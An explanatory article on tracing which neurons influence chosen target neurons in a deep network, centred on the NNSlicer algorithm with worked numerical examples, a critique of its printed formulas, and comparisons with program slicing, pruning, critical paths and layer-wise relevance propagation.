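# Tracing which neurons influence a chosen set of neurons in a deep network

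## Neurons, connections and the idea of a program slice

Dependency tracing finds which parts of a neural network most affect a chosen set of its neurons, called the target neurons. A trace works backward from the target neurons and scores each earlier neuron and connection by its effect on them. The best-known procedure is NNSlicer, which Zhang, Li and colleagues presented in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They adapted it from program slicing, a technique programmers use to find the lines of code that affect a particular value.

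People usually want such scores because they can protect or inspect only part of a network. A company that ships an image classifier inside a phone app may be able to hide only some of its weights from the phone's owner. An analyst who wants to know why the classifier mistook a bus for a truck may have time to inspect only a few hundred of its several million neurons. Both know which neurons they care about (here, the output for "truck") and must choose among the many that feed into them.

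### The weighted sum

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The result y is the neuron's activation. The x's are the activations of earlier neurons, and each weighted link is a connection, or synapse. Training sets the weights. For example, a neuron might have three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 1 and weights 1.5, −1 and 0.05. The products are 3, −1 and 0.05, which add up to an activation of 2.05.

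Most networks then pass the sum through another simple function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the second input in the example rose from 1 to 4, the sum would fall to −0.95 and the ReLU would output zero. Zhang and colleagues count a ReLU as a separate neuron with one incoming connection.

Neurons come in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layers before it. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every activation of the previous layer, so 10 neurons with 20 inputs make 200 connections. Convolutional layers, which are standard for images, use filters. A filter is a small set of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a layer with 32 filters, each of which sums a 3-by-3 patch over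 16 channels (a channel is the grid of numbers that one earlier filter produces) and so has 144 connections. They treat each filter as one neuron that fires many times on a single image.

The gradient of an output with respect to a weight or activation is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed.

### Static and dynamic slices of a program

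A programmer who finds a wrong value near the end of a long program usually rereads only the relevant code. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) turned this habit into an algorithm. The programmer supplies a slicing criterion, which is a statement and the variables to observe there. The slice is what remains after deleting statements, provided that the observed variables take the same values as in the original program whenever the original terminates.

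The program below adds one statement, line 2, to a five-line example of Weiser's. The criterion is the value of Z at line 6.

| Line | Statement | Static slice | Dynamic slice for X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | READ(X) | in | in |
| 2 | W := X * 10 | out | out |
| 3 | IF X < 1 | in | in |
| 4 | THEN Z := 1 | in | in |
| 5 | ELSE Z := 2 | in | out |
| 6 | WRITE(Z) | out | in |

Working backward from line 6, we keep lines 4 and 5 because both assign Z. Line 3 assigns nothing, but we keep it because it determines which of the two runs. We also keep line 1 because it sets X, which line 3 tests. We can remove line 2 because it only computes W, which doesn't affect Z.

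This slice is static, meaning that it has to hold for every input. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, fixed the input instead. Their criterion adds a particular input to the statement and the variables, and their slice has to reproduce the observed values for that one run. With X = 0 the program takes the THEN branch, line 5 never executes, and the dynamic slice drops it. (Line 6 appears only in the dynamic slice because Korel and Laski insist on keeping the statement in the criterion. In their experience programmers can get lost without it.)

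A dynamic slice can be much smaller than a static one. Korel and Laski ran a 15-instruction sorting program on a two-element array that was already in order and asked what determined the final value of the second element. The dynamic slice contained two instructions, the one that reads the array and the one that prints it. A static analysis that treats the whole array as one variable must also keep the assignments in the sorting loop. However, a dynamic slice is valid for only one run. Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues addressed this in *Union Slices for Program Maintenance* by taking the union of the dynamic slices from many test cases.

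None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest possible slice. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find it, because that would require deciding whether two arbitrary pieces of code compute the same function. His own method considers only which variables each statement reads and assigns, and it errs toward keeping too much, which is tolerable for ordinary programs. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covered all the slices of 43 programs, the largest of 136,000 lines. The average slice from the most precise slicer contained just under one-third of the program.

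### Why a yes-or-no answer fails in a network

A network is also a kind of program, with neurons in place of statements, so Weiser's backward tracing works on it too, but the resulting slice can include most of the network. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method on a toy network with layers of 2, 3, 2 and 2 neurons, which makes 9 neurons and 16 connections. If the target is one of the two outputs and the slice keeps everything that can reach it, the slice has 8 of the 9 neurons and 14 of the 16 connections. It leaves out only the other output and its two incoming connections. With more fully connected layers, the slice becomes an even larger share of the network, because only the last layer loses anything.

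Fixing the input helps less here than it did for the program. On a given image, some ReLU neurons output zero, and a dynamic slice could leave them out, much as it left out line 5. It would still keep every neuron with a nonzero activation and a path to the target, however small that neuron's effect. Leaving out the neurons that output zero may also be a mistake. If a neuron is usually active, its zero output on this image may be the reason for the network's output. This is one argument for comparing each activation with its average, as NNSlicer does.

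All three inputs affect the neuron with products 3, −1 and 0.05, so a yes-or-no test keeps them all without measuring how much each one matters. Removing the third lowers the sum only from 2.05 to 2, while removing the first makes the sum negative, which the ReLU turns into zero. Someone who can trace only some of the inputs needs these sizes and a cut-off below which to ignore an input. The signs matter too, because the second input lowers the sum and a method that kept only positive contributions would miss it.

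Software engineers had already run into a milder form of the problem. The 2010 technical report *Probabilistic Slicing for Predictive Impact Analysis* distinguished between "whether" a change affects a statement, which an ordinary slice records, and "how much". In 2013 Santelices, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantitative Program Slicing*, tested a way of measuring the "how much". Their tool reruns a program's tests many times, each time replacing the value that one statement computes with a different value, and counts how often every other statement changes as a result. (This looks forward from a cause to its effects, where a dependency trace looks backward, but the scoring problem is the same.)

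They then made real changes to three Java programs and checked which statements were affected. In an XML parser of about 3,500 lines, the top tenth of their ranking contained about two-thirds of the affected statements. Ranking the same slice by distance from the change, without scores, put only a third of them in the top tenth. This result is encouraging for graded scores, though it comes from seven changes per program.

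Much of the difficulty comes from density, so a network with few connections is far easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They examined how one model picks the right closing quotation mark in Python code and found that it uses four components. These have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the task uses. A person could follow 41 connections by hand. Even here, a yes-or-no trace would return more than the task needs, and Gao and colleagues had to train a separate pruning procedure to isolate the relevant part.

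A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a large fraction of the weights in such models, counting those that are zero, can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. These results don't make yes-or-no tracing work for the networks people deploy. Gao and colleagues consider their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

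### The definition of a network slice

Zhang and colleagues define the graded version formally. A model M = (N, S) consists of a set N of neurons and a set S of synapses. A slicing criterion C = (I, O) pairs a set I of input samples with a set O of target neurons. The slice for C consists of the neurons N_C ⊆ N and synapses S_C ⊆ S that contribute more than a predetermined threshold to the value of any target in O for any input in I.

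If "any" means "at least one", which seems the natural reading, and c(n, o, ξ) stands for the contribution of neuron n to target o on input ξ, then the neurons of the slice are

N_C = { n ∈ N : |c(n, o, ξ)| > τ for some o ∈ O and some ξ ∈ I }

where τ is the threshold. The synapses follow the same rule. The bars around c mean that a strong negative contribution counts as much as a strong positive one.

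This slice is dynamic because it is computed for a particular set of inputs, I. On the reading above, adding samples to I can enlarge the slice but never shrink it, just as adding test cases enlarges a union slice. The choice of I and O depends on the job. To detect images that an attacker had doctored to fool a classifier, Zhang and colleagues computed a slice for each image, using the label the classifier had assigned as the target. To cut a classifier down to a few categories, they put all the images of those categories into I and the matching outputs into O. They left static slices, which would hold for every input, to future work.

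Their definition also restricts O to output neurons. They suggest that slicing for a neuron in the middle of the network would be interesting, much as a programmer inspects an intermediate variable, but they did not try it. A backward trace could in principle start from such a neuron, and "target neurons" here includes both kinds.

Unlike Weiser's definition, this one does not fix the meaning of its central term, c. The code determines whether a statement assigns a variable that the criterion needs, but c could be almost any measure of a neuron's effect. NNSlicer computes c by a backward pass through the network. Other methods use gradients or the strength of the activations, and the methods can select different neurons for the slice.

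Weiser could also prove that his slice behaves like the original program at the point of interest. A network slice has no such guarantee, because it omits parts that have small effects, and many small effects can add up to a large one. Experiments are needed to test whether a given slice preserves the behaviour of the target neurons, and whether its members matter more than a random selection of the same size.

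### Parts that have to go together

In the literature on pruning, which means making a network smaller by removing parts of it, "dependency" has a different meaning: parts depend on each other if they have to be removed together for the remaining network to run. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2023) study how to find these groups of parts in *DepGraph*. For example, deleting neuron k from the middle of a network means deleting both its incoming weights, which form row k of one weight matrix, and its outgoing weights, which form column k of the next. Otherwise the two matrices no longer have compatible dimensions. Residual connections create further dependencies because they add the input of a block of layers to its output. The input and output must have the same number of channels, so deleting a channel from one means deleting the matching channel from the other.

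Fang and colleagues find these groups automatically from the architecture. They treat the input side and the output side of every operation as separate nodes in a graph and link each output to the input it feeds. They also link the two sides of a single operation if removing channel k on one side forces the removal of channel k on the other. For example, they link the two sides of batch normalisation because it rescales each channel separately, but not those of a convolution, because its input and output channels are different dimensions of its weights. All the nodes reachable from a starting node form one group.

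A yes-or-no answer suits this purpose because two matrices either fit or they don't. The relation is symmetric (if A has to go with B, B has to go with A) and is the same for every input. Influence on a target neuron, by contrast, runs in one direction, comes in degrees and varies with the input. An engineer can't tell from a group whether its members matter, so pruning methods need a separate importance score. Fang and colleagues base theirs on the size of the weights. *PruneNAS* (2026) describes graph-based pruning methods as relying on importance criteria fixed in advance.

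The two kinds of dependency can also conflict. A trace may give one channel a high score and another channel in the same structural group a score near zero, but the unimportant channel can't be deleted alone. Setting its weights to zero instead keeps the matrices' shapes, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from the zeros.

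## Tracing backward from the target neurons, step by step

NNSlicer computes a slice in three phases. Profiling finds the average activation of every neuron over a reference dataset. Forward analysis runs the input of interest through the network and compares each neuron's activation with its average. Backward analysis starts at the target neurons and scores the neurons and connections that feed them. It then repeats this one layer back for the neurons it kept, and continues until it reaches the input layer.

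### Choosing the targets, inputs and reference data

To study one class, such as "truck", the user makes that class's output neuron the target. To study several, the user puts all their output neurons in the target set, and the trace adds up the scores they generate. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the last layer's sums into probabilities. NNSlicer has no rule for softmax, so in practice the trace starts from the sums.

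The target could also be a neuron in the middle of the network, since no step of the algorithm requires the target to be an output. The trace would start at that neuron and leave out all later layers.

The choice of inputs determines what the slice describes. If the classifier labels a photograph of a bus "truck", researchers can trace that one photograph to look for the source of the mistake. To look for the parts of the network that usually drive the "truck" output, they can run the trace on 1,000 photographs of trucks.

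The averages come from a reference dataset. Zhang and colleagues use the whole training set, so their scores describe how an input makes the target differ from its value on an average training image. If the reference set contained only photographs of buses, a neuron that responds equally to every bus would have a relative activation near zero, and the trace would instead pick out whatever is unusual about the bus in the input. Zhang and colleagues don't compare reference sets, so it's unclear how much the choice matters in practice.

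### Profiling and forward analysis

In the profiling phase, every sample ξ in the reference dataset D goes through the network, and the program records the activation y(ξ) of each neuron. The average is

ȳ = (1/|D|) × Σ y(ξ), summed over all ξ in D

where |D| is the number of samples. These averages depend on neither the targets nor the inputs of interest, so one profiling run serves every later trace on the same model.

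The forward analysis runs a sample of interest through the network and subtracts the average from each activation:

Δy(ξ) = y(ξ) − ȳ

This is the relative activation. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from differential power analysis, which infers what a chip is computing from the electricity it uses. A single power reading is of little use, but the difference between readings on different inputs can reveal a lot. They argue that the same is true of activations.

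Suppose that a target neuron o takes four inputs:

o = 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃ + 0.05h₄

The table gives each input's average and its value on one image.

| Neuron | Weight | Average | Value on this image | Relative activation | Weight × relative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| h₃ | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| h₄ | 0.05 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.3 |

The target's average is 9.05 and its value on this image is 14.55, so Δo = 5.5. The last column adds up to exactly this number. The same is true of any weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. (Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to the sum. It cancels in the subtraction.)

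The ranking in the last column is very different from a ranking by activation. On this image h₁ supplies 10.2 of the 14.55, or 70 percent, but it supplies about as much on every image and so explains almost none of the change. The output of h₃ is zero, which raises the target by 2 because h₃ normally lowers it. The relative activation of h₄ is the largest of the four, but its weight is so small that it hardly changes the target. Cases like h₄ are why the procedure needs a backward phase. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a neuron can react strongly to pictures of cats and contribute nothing to the output for "truck".

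Zhang and colleagues' slides set every average in the example network to zero, so relative activation equals ordinary activation and these differences don't appear.

Convolutional filters need an extra step because each one produces many activations on a single image. Zhang and colleagues average a filter's activations over all positions, which discards information about where it fired. Suppose a filter covers 100 positions and normally outputs 1 at each. If it outputs 10 at ten positions and 0 at the other ninety, its average is still 1 and its relative activation is 0, so the trace would ignore it even though its behaviour on this image is unusual. An implementer also has to keep the values at individual positions, because one of the backward rules below compares them.

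### Scoring the inputs of one neuron

The backward phase keeps a running score, CONTRIB, for every neuron and connection. Take a neuron n that already has a score, CONTRIBₙ, and whose activation is a weighted sum of inputs x₁, …, xₖ. The local contribution of input i is

contribᵢ = CONTRIBₙ × Δy × wᵢΔxᵢ

where Δy is the relative activation of n and Δxᵢ is that of the input. The program then adds only the sign of this number to the running scores:

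CONTRIB of neuron i ← CONTRIB of neuron i + sign(contribᵢ)

The connection from neuron i to n gets the same +1 or −1, so all scores are whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues discard the size of local contributions because their scales can vary greatly between operations.

The sign shows whether an input pushed n in the direction in which n actually moved. If n is above its average and wᵢΔxᵢ is positive, input i helped, and it gets the same sign as n. If n is below its average and wᵢΔxᵢ is positive, the input resisted the fall and gets the opposite sign. (Zhang and colleagues describe this second case as enlarging the negativity of n. The formula is right and the description is backwards.)

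As a result, a positive score doesn't always mean that a neuron raised the target. If the "truck" output is below its average on some image, a neuron that lowered it further gets +1. NNSlicer counts both positive and negative scores toward the slice, whereas effective paths, the closest earlier method, keep only the parts of a network with a positive effect on the prediction.

NNSlicer has rules for five operations. Two are average pooling and max pooling, which shrink a grid of activations by replacing each small patch with its average or maximum.

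| Operation | Output | Local contribution of an input |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (convolutional and fully connected layers) | y = Σ wᵢxᵢ | CONTRIBₙ × Δy × wᵢΔxᵢ |
| Average (average pooling) | y = (1/k) Σ xᵢ | CONTRIBₙ × Δy × Δxᵢ |
| Maximum (max pooling) | y = the largest xᵢ | CONTRIBₙ × Δy × Δxᵢ if xᵢ = y, otherwise 0 |
| ReLU | y = x if x > 0, otherwise 0 | CONTRIBₙ × Δy × Δx if x > 0, otherwise 0 |
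| Scale (batch normalisation) | y = (x − μ)/σ | CONTRIBₙ × Δy × Δx |

The average rule omits the factor 1/k, which does not affect the sign. In the last row, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that a batch normalisation layer uses to rescale its input.

### The cut-off

If every input with a nonzero local contribution got a score, the trace would spread through almost the whole network. NNSlicer therefore drops the least important inputs at each step. It sorts the inputs of n by the size of their local contributions, smallest first, and finds the largest j for which

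|w₁Δx₁ + … + wⱼΔxⱼ| / |y| < θ

The user sets the threshold θ. The first j inputs get no score from n. Since CONTRIBₙ × Δy is the same for every input of n, the order depends only on the size of wᵢΔxᵢ.

In the example, the order is h₁, h₄, h₃, h₂. With θ = 0.1, dropping h₁ gives 0.2/14.55 = 0.014, and dropping h₄ as well gives 0.5/14.55 = 0.034, which is still below the threshold. Also dropping h₃ would give 2.5/14.55 = 0.172, which is above it, so the trace drops only h₁ and h₄ and keeps h₂ and h₃. If the target starts with a score of 1, the local contributions are 1 × 5.5 × 3 = 16.5 for h₂ and 1 × 5.5 × 2 = 11 for h₃, and each gets +1.

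This result depends on the reference data. If the average of h₁ were 3 instead of 5, its term would be 2 × 2.1 = 4.2, the largest of the four, and the trace would drop only h₄.

### The whole backward pass

The complete procedure for one slice, with two corrections that the printed algorithm needs, is as follows.

1. Set the score of every neuron and connection to 0, then set the score of each target neuron to 1.
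2. Go to the last layer that contains a neuron with a nonzero score.
3. For each such neuron, compute the local contributions of its inputs with the rule for its operation.
4. Sort these inputs by the size of their local contributions and drop the smallest ones, as far as θ allows.
5. Add the sign of each remaining local contribution to the scores of the input neuron and its connection.
6. Move back one layer and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the trace reaches the input or has no neurons left to follow.
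7. Repeat the whole pass for every sample in the slicing criterion and add up the scores.

The slice consists of the neurons and connections with nonzero totals. A user can make it smaller by raising θ or by keeping only those with the largest totals.

To follow the example back another step, suppose that h₂ and h₃ are ReLUs with inputs of their own:

h₂ = ReLU(3p − q)
h₃ = ReLU(q − r)

Suppose also that p = 1, q = 2 and r = 0 on every reference image. Then h₂ is 1 and h₃ is 2 on all of these images, which matches their averages in the table. On the image of interest, p = 2, q = 2 and r = 5. The sum inside h₂ is 4, so h₂ = 4. The sum inside h₃ is −3, so h₃ = 0.

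The trace reaches h₂ with a score of +1. The sum inside h₂ is positive, so the ReLU rule applies. The sum has risen by 3 along with the output, so the sum also gets +1. Of the two neurons that feed the sum, p has a relative activation of 1 and a weight of 3, so it gets +1 too, while q has a relative activation of 0 and gets nothing. The trace correctly attributes the rise in h₂ to p.

Step 6 goes back one layer at a time because of residual connections. These let a neuron feed a later sum both directly and through the layers in between, so its score is incomplete until the trace has covered both routes. The printed pseudocode moves on from every scored input at once, which could pass back an incomplete score, but Zhang and colleagues note that in practice each iteration deals with a single layer. The addition at the end of a residual block needs no separate rule because it is a weighted sum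 in which every weight is 1.

### Two gaps in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode initialises all scores to 0 and never changes the scores of the targets. Every local contribution is a multiple of CONTRIBₙ, so a program that followed the pseudocode exactly would give every neuron a score of 0 and return an empty slice. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the slice starts with the target neurons in it, so they must have intended a nonzero starting value, though their slides don't show one either. Any positive starting value gives the same result as 1, since only the sign goes into the scores.

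Each target could instead start at +1 if it is above its average and −1 if it is below. A positive score would then mean that a neuron raised the target, which is easier to interpret, but the result changes when there are several targets. Suppose a neuron raises the "bus" output above its average and pushes the "truck" output below its average. If both targets start at +1, the neuron scores +2 because it contributed to both changes. With the alternative starting values, it scores +1 for raising "bus" and −1 for lowering "truck". These sum to 0, so the neuron drops out of the slice even though it separates the two classes.

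The printed formula for the cut-off also has an error, because its sum runs to k, the total number of inputs, instead of j, the number dropped. In the example, it gives 5.5/14.55 = 0.378 for every j, so it can't be used to choose j. Replacing k with j gives the rule above, which fits the paper's surrounding text.

The slides by Zhang and colleagues give another version of the cut-off. It takes the largest j for which

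wⱼxⱼ + … + wₖxₖ > θ × (w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)

This version adds up the inputs that the trace keeps, while the paper's formula adds up the ones it drops. It also uses actual activations instead of relative ones. A higher θ now keeps more inputs, whereas in the paper it keeps fewer. In the example, with the inputs in the same order as before, θ = 0.1 means the kept inputs must sum to more than 1.455. The last input, h₂, contributes 4, so the trace keeps only h₂. With θ = 0.9 the sum must exceed 13.095, and the trace keeps all four inputs because h₁, which contributes most of the sum, is first in the order and so is added last. Using the same θ in both versions would produce very different slices.

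The two formulas also make different assumptions about what happens to the dropped neurons. Setting h₁ and h₄ to their averages lowers the target from 14.55 to 14.05, the 3.4 percent change that the paper's formula measures. Deleting them lowers it to 4. Zhang and colleagues say that θ keeps the effect of exclusions small enough for the slice to make predictions without retraining. In this example, that is true only if constants replace the dropped neurons. The slides' formula uses actual activations, which is closer to measuring deletion. Zhang and colleagues promise to release their code, which would show which formula they used.

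### Where the trace loses a cause

The ReLU rule gives a score of 0 to the input of any ReLU that is switched off. In the example, h₃ was off because r jumped from 0 to 5, and this accounts for 2 of the 5.5 by which the target rose. The trace keeps h₃ because it compares activations with their averages, a step meant to find neurons that matter because they are off. But the ReLU rule gives the sum inside h₃ a score of 0, so the trace never reaches r. A rule that also followed a ReLU with a positive average would reach r, but the slice would be larger.

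Max pooling has a similar problem. Suppose a pooling neuron outputs the larger of two activations, which are 1 and 6 on every reference image, so its average output is 6. On the image of interest the activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 2. The output fell by 4 because the second input fell from 6 to 0, but the rule scores only the input that currently equals the output. The second input therefore gets no score, and the first gets a negative score because it rose from 1 to 2 while the output fell. The trace then continues from the first input.

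Averages cause a subtler error. Applying a weighted sum to the average input gives the average output, but this isn't generally true of a ReLU. Suppose a ReLU's input is 6 on half of the reference images and −10 on the other half. The average input is −2, but the output is 6 or 0, which averages 3. If the input is 1 on the image of interest, the output is also 1, so the input is 3 above its average and the output is 2 below its own. The printed rule multiplies these two relative activations and gets a negative number, so the input appears to have a negative influence on the output, even though it entirely determines the output. Every score that the trace passes back through this ReLU then has the wrong sign.

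Batch normalisation can produce the same error. The printed formula has no learned multiplier, but most batch normalisation layers have one, and it can be negative. When it is negative, the output falls as the input rises, and the rule again reverses the sign. An implementer can avoid this by merging the layer into the weights of the one before it, which leaves a single weighted sum.

Scores can also cancel. Suppose that neuron g feeds two others, a and b, which copy it, and that the target is 5a − 2b. Neurons g, a and b are each 1 on average and 2 on the image of interest, so the target rises from 3 to 6. The contribution through a rises by 5 and the contribution through b falls by 2. Both changes are large enough to pass the cut-off at θ = 0.1, so a scores +1 and b scores −1. One layer back, g gets +1 through a and −1 through b, for a total of 0. The slice therefore leaves out g, although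 g caused the entire change, and the trace doesn't continue to the neurons before g. The two connections from g keep their scores of +1 and −1, so they stay in the slice even though g isn't in it.

The effects along a and b would cancel even if the one along a were a thousand times larger, because only signs enter the score. In a wide layer, a neuron's score is the number of later neurons it pushed in the "right" direction minus the number it pushed in the "wrong" one, so many small effects can outweigh one large effect. Keeping separate counts of positive and negative scores would add little overhead and would at least leave g in the slice.

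Finally, contributions can cancel in the cut-off calculation. If h₃ in the first example is 5 on the image of interest, the four terms are 0.2, 3, −3 and 0.3, and the target is 9.55, only 0.5 above its average. Dropping all four inputs gives 0.5/9.55 = 0.052, which is below θ = 0.1. The rule uses the largest j that satisfies the condition, so the trace drops every input and ends at the target, even though h₂ and h₃ each moved it by 3. This can happen at any weighted sum that is close enough to its average. A program that adds inputs to the dropped set one at a time and stops when the ratio first exceeds θ would keep h₂ and h₃. It is unclear from the text which method the original program uses.

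These examples don't require unusual numbers, but they are constructed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such errors occur in a trained network or what effect any single rule has on its own.

### Adding up the samples

On one image, a connection in a fully connected layer can score only −1, 0 or +1, because it feeds a single neuron that fires once. A trace on one image therefore gives the connections signs but doesn't rank them. Over 1,000 images, a connection's total score can range from −1,000 to 1,000, so the connections can be ranked.

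Totals from different layers aren't comparable. If the only target is one output neuron, each neuron in the layer before it can get at most one point per image, while a neuron further back that feeds 500 others can get up to 500. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem when they use the scores for pruning by ranking connections within each layer and removing the same share from every layer.

Summing also departs from the paper's formal definition, under which extra samples can only enlarge the slice. The algorithm drops a neuron that scores +1 on one image and −1 on another, because its total is 0. Such a neuron might help the classifier on daytime photographs and hurt it on nighttime ones, which an analyst would probably want to know. Taking the union of the slices for individual images would follow the definition more closely but give a larger slice.

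Zhang and colleagues use slices to detect doctored images without adding up samples. They turn each image's slice into a list with one number per connection, and train a decision tree to predict the image's label from the list. An image is suspicious if the tree and the original network disagree about its label. This method requires slices to differ consistently between classes, but not every score has to identify a cause correctly, so successful detection is only indirect evidence that the scores are right.

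### What a trace costs

Zhang and colleagues wrote NNSlicer in Python with the TensorFlow library and timed it on a server with two GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. They ran it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and two larger image classifiers with residual connections, ResNet10 and ResNet18. The times below are in seconds per image.

| Model | Weights and other parameters | Forward, single image | Backward, single image | Total, single image | Total, in batches |
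|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42,784 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet10 | 300,000 | 8.9 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 3.4 |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 9.6 | 543.0 | 552.6 | 41.2 |

The totals are sums of the reported phases. For ResNet18 in batches, the paper's text gives 45.2 seconds in one place and about 40 in another. The totals exclude profiling because it happens once per model. Profiling takes as long per image as the forward analysis, so profiling ResNet18 on 50,000 images in batches, at 0.8 seconds per image, would take about 11 hours.

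On ResNet18, the backward phase takes 98 percent of the time for a single image. It sorts and scores the inputs of every neuron it follows, while the forward phase only runs the network and records activations. Batches are faster because the forward phase can process many images together on the GPUs. The program then splits the images into smaller groups and traces each group backward in a separate CPU thread, which is possible because each image's trace doesn't depend on the others.

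These speeds are adequate for examining a few mistakes but slow for uses that need thousands of slices. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector of doctored images on slices from 10,000 normal images. With ResNet10, computing those slices takes about nine and a half hours, at 3.4 seconds each. With ResNet18, it would take nearly five days, which agrees with their estimate of several days on a single machine. They consider this acceptable because companies often train models on large clusters for weeks. But training happens once, and a detector also has to compute a slice for every new image it checks. On that hardware, ResNet18 would need about 40 seconds per image, or over nine minutes for an image that arrives alone, which is too slow for most live services.

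The number of parameters is a poor guide to how long the backward phase takes. ResNet10 has about 7 times as many parameters as LeNet, and its backward phase took 60 times as long on a single image. ResNet18 has about 37 times as many as ResNet10, but its backward phase took only 18 times as long. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test any larger ones.

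### Networks that the five rules don't cover

The five rules are enough for most convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues say that NNSlicer doesn't support some other networks, including graph networks and recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. They expect that rules for new operations would be easy to add.

Attention layers, which are central to transformers, also have no rule in NNSlicer and may be harder to handle. An attention layer computes weighted sums, but it calculates the weights from each input, so both numbers in every product can change. Suppose an attention weight goes from 1 to 3 and the activation it multiplies goes from 2 to 5. The product rises from 2 to 15. The change in the weight alone would add 4, and the change in the activation alone would add 3. The other 6 comes from the two changing together, and a rule for attention would need a way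 to divide it between them. The weighted-sum rule doesn't need one because its weights are fixed.

Later work on slicing networks doesn't always trace backward. *NeuSemSlice* (2024) borrows the idea from software maintenance, where a slice isolates the code that a programmer needs to change. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reuses part of a trained network for a new task and needs no backward pass to select that part. It counts how often the neurons at either end of a weight are active on the new task's data and combines this count with the size of the weight. Zhang and Li were also the first two authors on NNSlicer, and their newer method works on language models as well as image classifiers.

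## Other ways to trace influence, from critical paths to circuits in language models

Any method of tracing influence needs rules for which neurons can be targets, what quantity passes backward and when to drop an input. These rules largely determine how much computation the method needs. Other methods use different rules from NNSlicer's. Unlike NNSlicer, some can rank a neuron's inputs on a single image or trace influence through a transformer.

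### Critical paths in image classifiers

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, select neurons without tracing backward from a target. They attach a gate to each channel of the network, which is a non-negative number that multiplies the channel's activations. For an image x, they keep the weights fixed and search for the gates that minimise

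L(f(x), f(x, λ)) + γ × (λ₁ + … + λₖ)

Here f(x) is the original prediction, f(x, λ) is the prediction with the gates λ in place, and L measures the difference between them. The second term penalises large gates, so the search pushes a gate to zero if the prediction doesn't need that channel. The critical path consists of the channels whose gates stay above zero.

The target is the network's whole prediction rather than a neuron the user picks, and γ acts as a cut-off. The search takes many forward and backward passes and must be repeated for each image.

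A set of neurons that preserves the output can still leave out strong influences on it. Suppose a target adds up three inputs that contribute 10, −10 and 2. Closing the gates of the first two leaves the output at 2, so the search can discard both, although removing either one alone would change the output by 10. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues argue that paths found this way don't necessarily carry the information in the image that matters to the network. They instead select neurons by their contribution to the output. They prove that in ReLU networks the resulting paths are locally linear, so the gradient describes a path's response exactly for small enough changes to the image.

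Effective paths, which Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, are closer to NNSlicer. The trace starts at the output neuron for the predicted class. At each weighted sum, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, sorts the products from largest to smallest, and keeps the smallest number m of inputs for which

w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ θ × y

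where y is the neuron's activation and θ is a fraction such as 0.5. It then does the same for the neurons it kept. The path for a class is the union of the paths for many images of that class, and an image whose own path differs too much from it may be doctored. Tracing one image takes a single forward pass and a single backward pass, with no averages to compute beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues object that effective paths leave out neurons with negative contributions and include neurons that are large on every input. The four-input example in the previous section shows both problems. On the image of interest, the products for h₁ to h₄ were 10.2, 4, 0 and 0.35. With θ = 0.5, the kept products must add up to at least half the total, or 7.275. The product for h₁ is enough by itself, so the path contains only h₁, which supplies about the same amount on every image. If h₃ had been 3 instead of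 0, it would have lowered the target by 3, and the path would still have left it out. No θ up to 1 would change this, because the sum of the positive products reaches y before the rule gets to any negative one.

Both objections seem right if the goal is to explain why a target differs from its usual value. They matter less for detecting doctored images, and Zhang and colleagues limit the criticism to other applications.

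*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that uses activations and gradients to select neurons for a whole class, then deletes the rest from the higher layers. Each resulting network has 90 percent fewer neurons in those layers and classifies images only as belonging to its class or not, such as truck or not truck. On average, these networks accept 98.6 percent of the images in their class, but also 11 percent of the others. If one image in ten showed a truck, about half of the images accepted by a truck network with these rates would show something else.

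### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back an amount instead of a sign. Each neuron divides its relevance, R, among its inputs in proportion to their share of its weighted sum:

Rᵢ = (wᵢxᵢ / y) × R

A neuron that feeds several later neurons adds up the relevance it gets from each. ReLUs pass relevance through unchanged.

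The neuron from the first section has three products, 3, −1 and 0.05, and an activation of 2.05. If it is the target, it starts with a relevance equal to its activation, and its inputs receive 3, −1 and 0.05. If the target is in a later layer and this neuron has received a relevance of 4.1 from it, its inputs receive twice as much, 6, −2 and 0.1, which add up to 4.1. Relevance is conserved like this at every layer, apart from what goes to biases.

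The trace can start at any neuron. The user sets that neuron's relevance to its activation, sets the relevance of every other neuron in its layer to zero, and applies the rule backward from there. This takes one backward pass and needs no reference data. The basic rule has no cut-off, so the user must then rank the neurons and decide how many to keep.

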